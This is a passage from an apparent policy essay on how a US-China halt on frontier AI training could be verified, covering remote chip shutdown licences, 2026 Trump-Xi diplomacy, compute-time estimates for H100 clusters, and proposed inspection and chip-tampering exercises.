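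An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Stopping the chips remotely would be a far safer way to end a violation, and this is probably the best argument for having a remote stop between states. But if either country could sign licence renewals alone, it could keep its own chips running. Requiring both signatures would let each country shut down the other's chips at will, perhaps on the eve of a war. Sharing the signing key therefore helps only if some of the other keyholders are parties both countries trust, and it is hard to think of any.

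### The politics in autumn 2026

President Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September. Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), and the leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes the result as a continued, non-binding dialogue that includes talks on how the two countries would notify each other of incidents.

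On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also opposed combining efforts with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). By 2 October he had again rejected calls for joint safety work, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). When he and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi again asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

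Trump appears to prefer racing to a mutual halt because he expects to win. Neither inspectors nor a switch can change that preference, since both protect a country against cheating and he would refuse a halt even if both sides complied. Xi's preference is harder to judge. China gives up little by calling for coordination while it is behind, and a slowdown by the United States would help it catch up. Beijing's reaction to a suspected switch in Nvidia's H20 chip also suggests that it would resist any shutdown mechanism the United States could operate.

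The dialogue with China could still be useful. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Governments could do both before deciding whether they want a halt.

The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a deal between rivals would come out of a presidential emergency, with no time to spend several years building a technical bureaucracy. Negotiators would have to use whatever was ready. Hardware stops are still years away, so a hurried agreement would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, electricity meters and people who can disconnect a cable.

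### Whether monitoring without a remote stop is enough

Monitoring is enough if a country can notice a rival's violation and respond before the violation gives the rival a decisive lead. The IAEA plans its inspections on a similar principle. It aims to detect within a month the diversion of material that is ready for use in a bomb, but allows itself a year for material that needs much more processing.

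For AI, the time available depends on the number of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations. If larger clusters were equally efficient, the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations and a run a hundred times larger would take these times:

| H100s used | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
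| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

These figures are fairly encouraging about secret sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A site with 1,000 would need more than three years to complete the larger run, though better algorithms would shorten that time.

A large declared site is more worrying, because its owner could break the limit in an afternoon. The draft treaty allows up to 24 hours before inspectors must be given access to a suspected site, so the treaty would need people or instruments in the building all the time. A remote stop that relied on fourteen-day licences might not be faster, because the larger run could finish before the licences expired.

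Governments could test much of this without agreeing to halt anything. The United States and China could each let the other's inspectors monitor one data centre for a few months. At random times, the host would start forbidden training runs disguised as permitted work, and the inspectors would try to detect them. The two governments should also rehearse their response to a detected run, and measure how long it takes to get from the first warning to a decision, and from the decision to shutting down the last chip.

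Other laboratories should test licensed chips by attacking them without trying to hide the damage, because a state that openly broke a treaty would have the chips in its possession and would attack them the same way. Ansari thinks a state could defeat the protection on individual chips but not, in practice, on thousands. If that is right, a switch would still work after the state sent the inspectors home, unlike a camera. If a laboratory could free a whole data centre from the switch within days, the switch would delay a state by only those days.

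Suppose the tests showed that inspectors notice a forbidden run within a day, but that the governments then argue for two weeks. The twelve-day run would finish before they settled the dispute. A remote stop could halt it in time only if its licences lasted a few days and both governments had agreed in advance to let them expire during a dispute.
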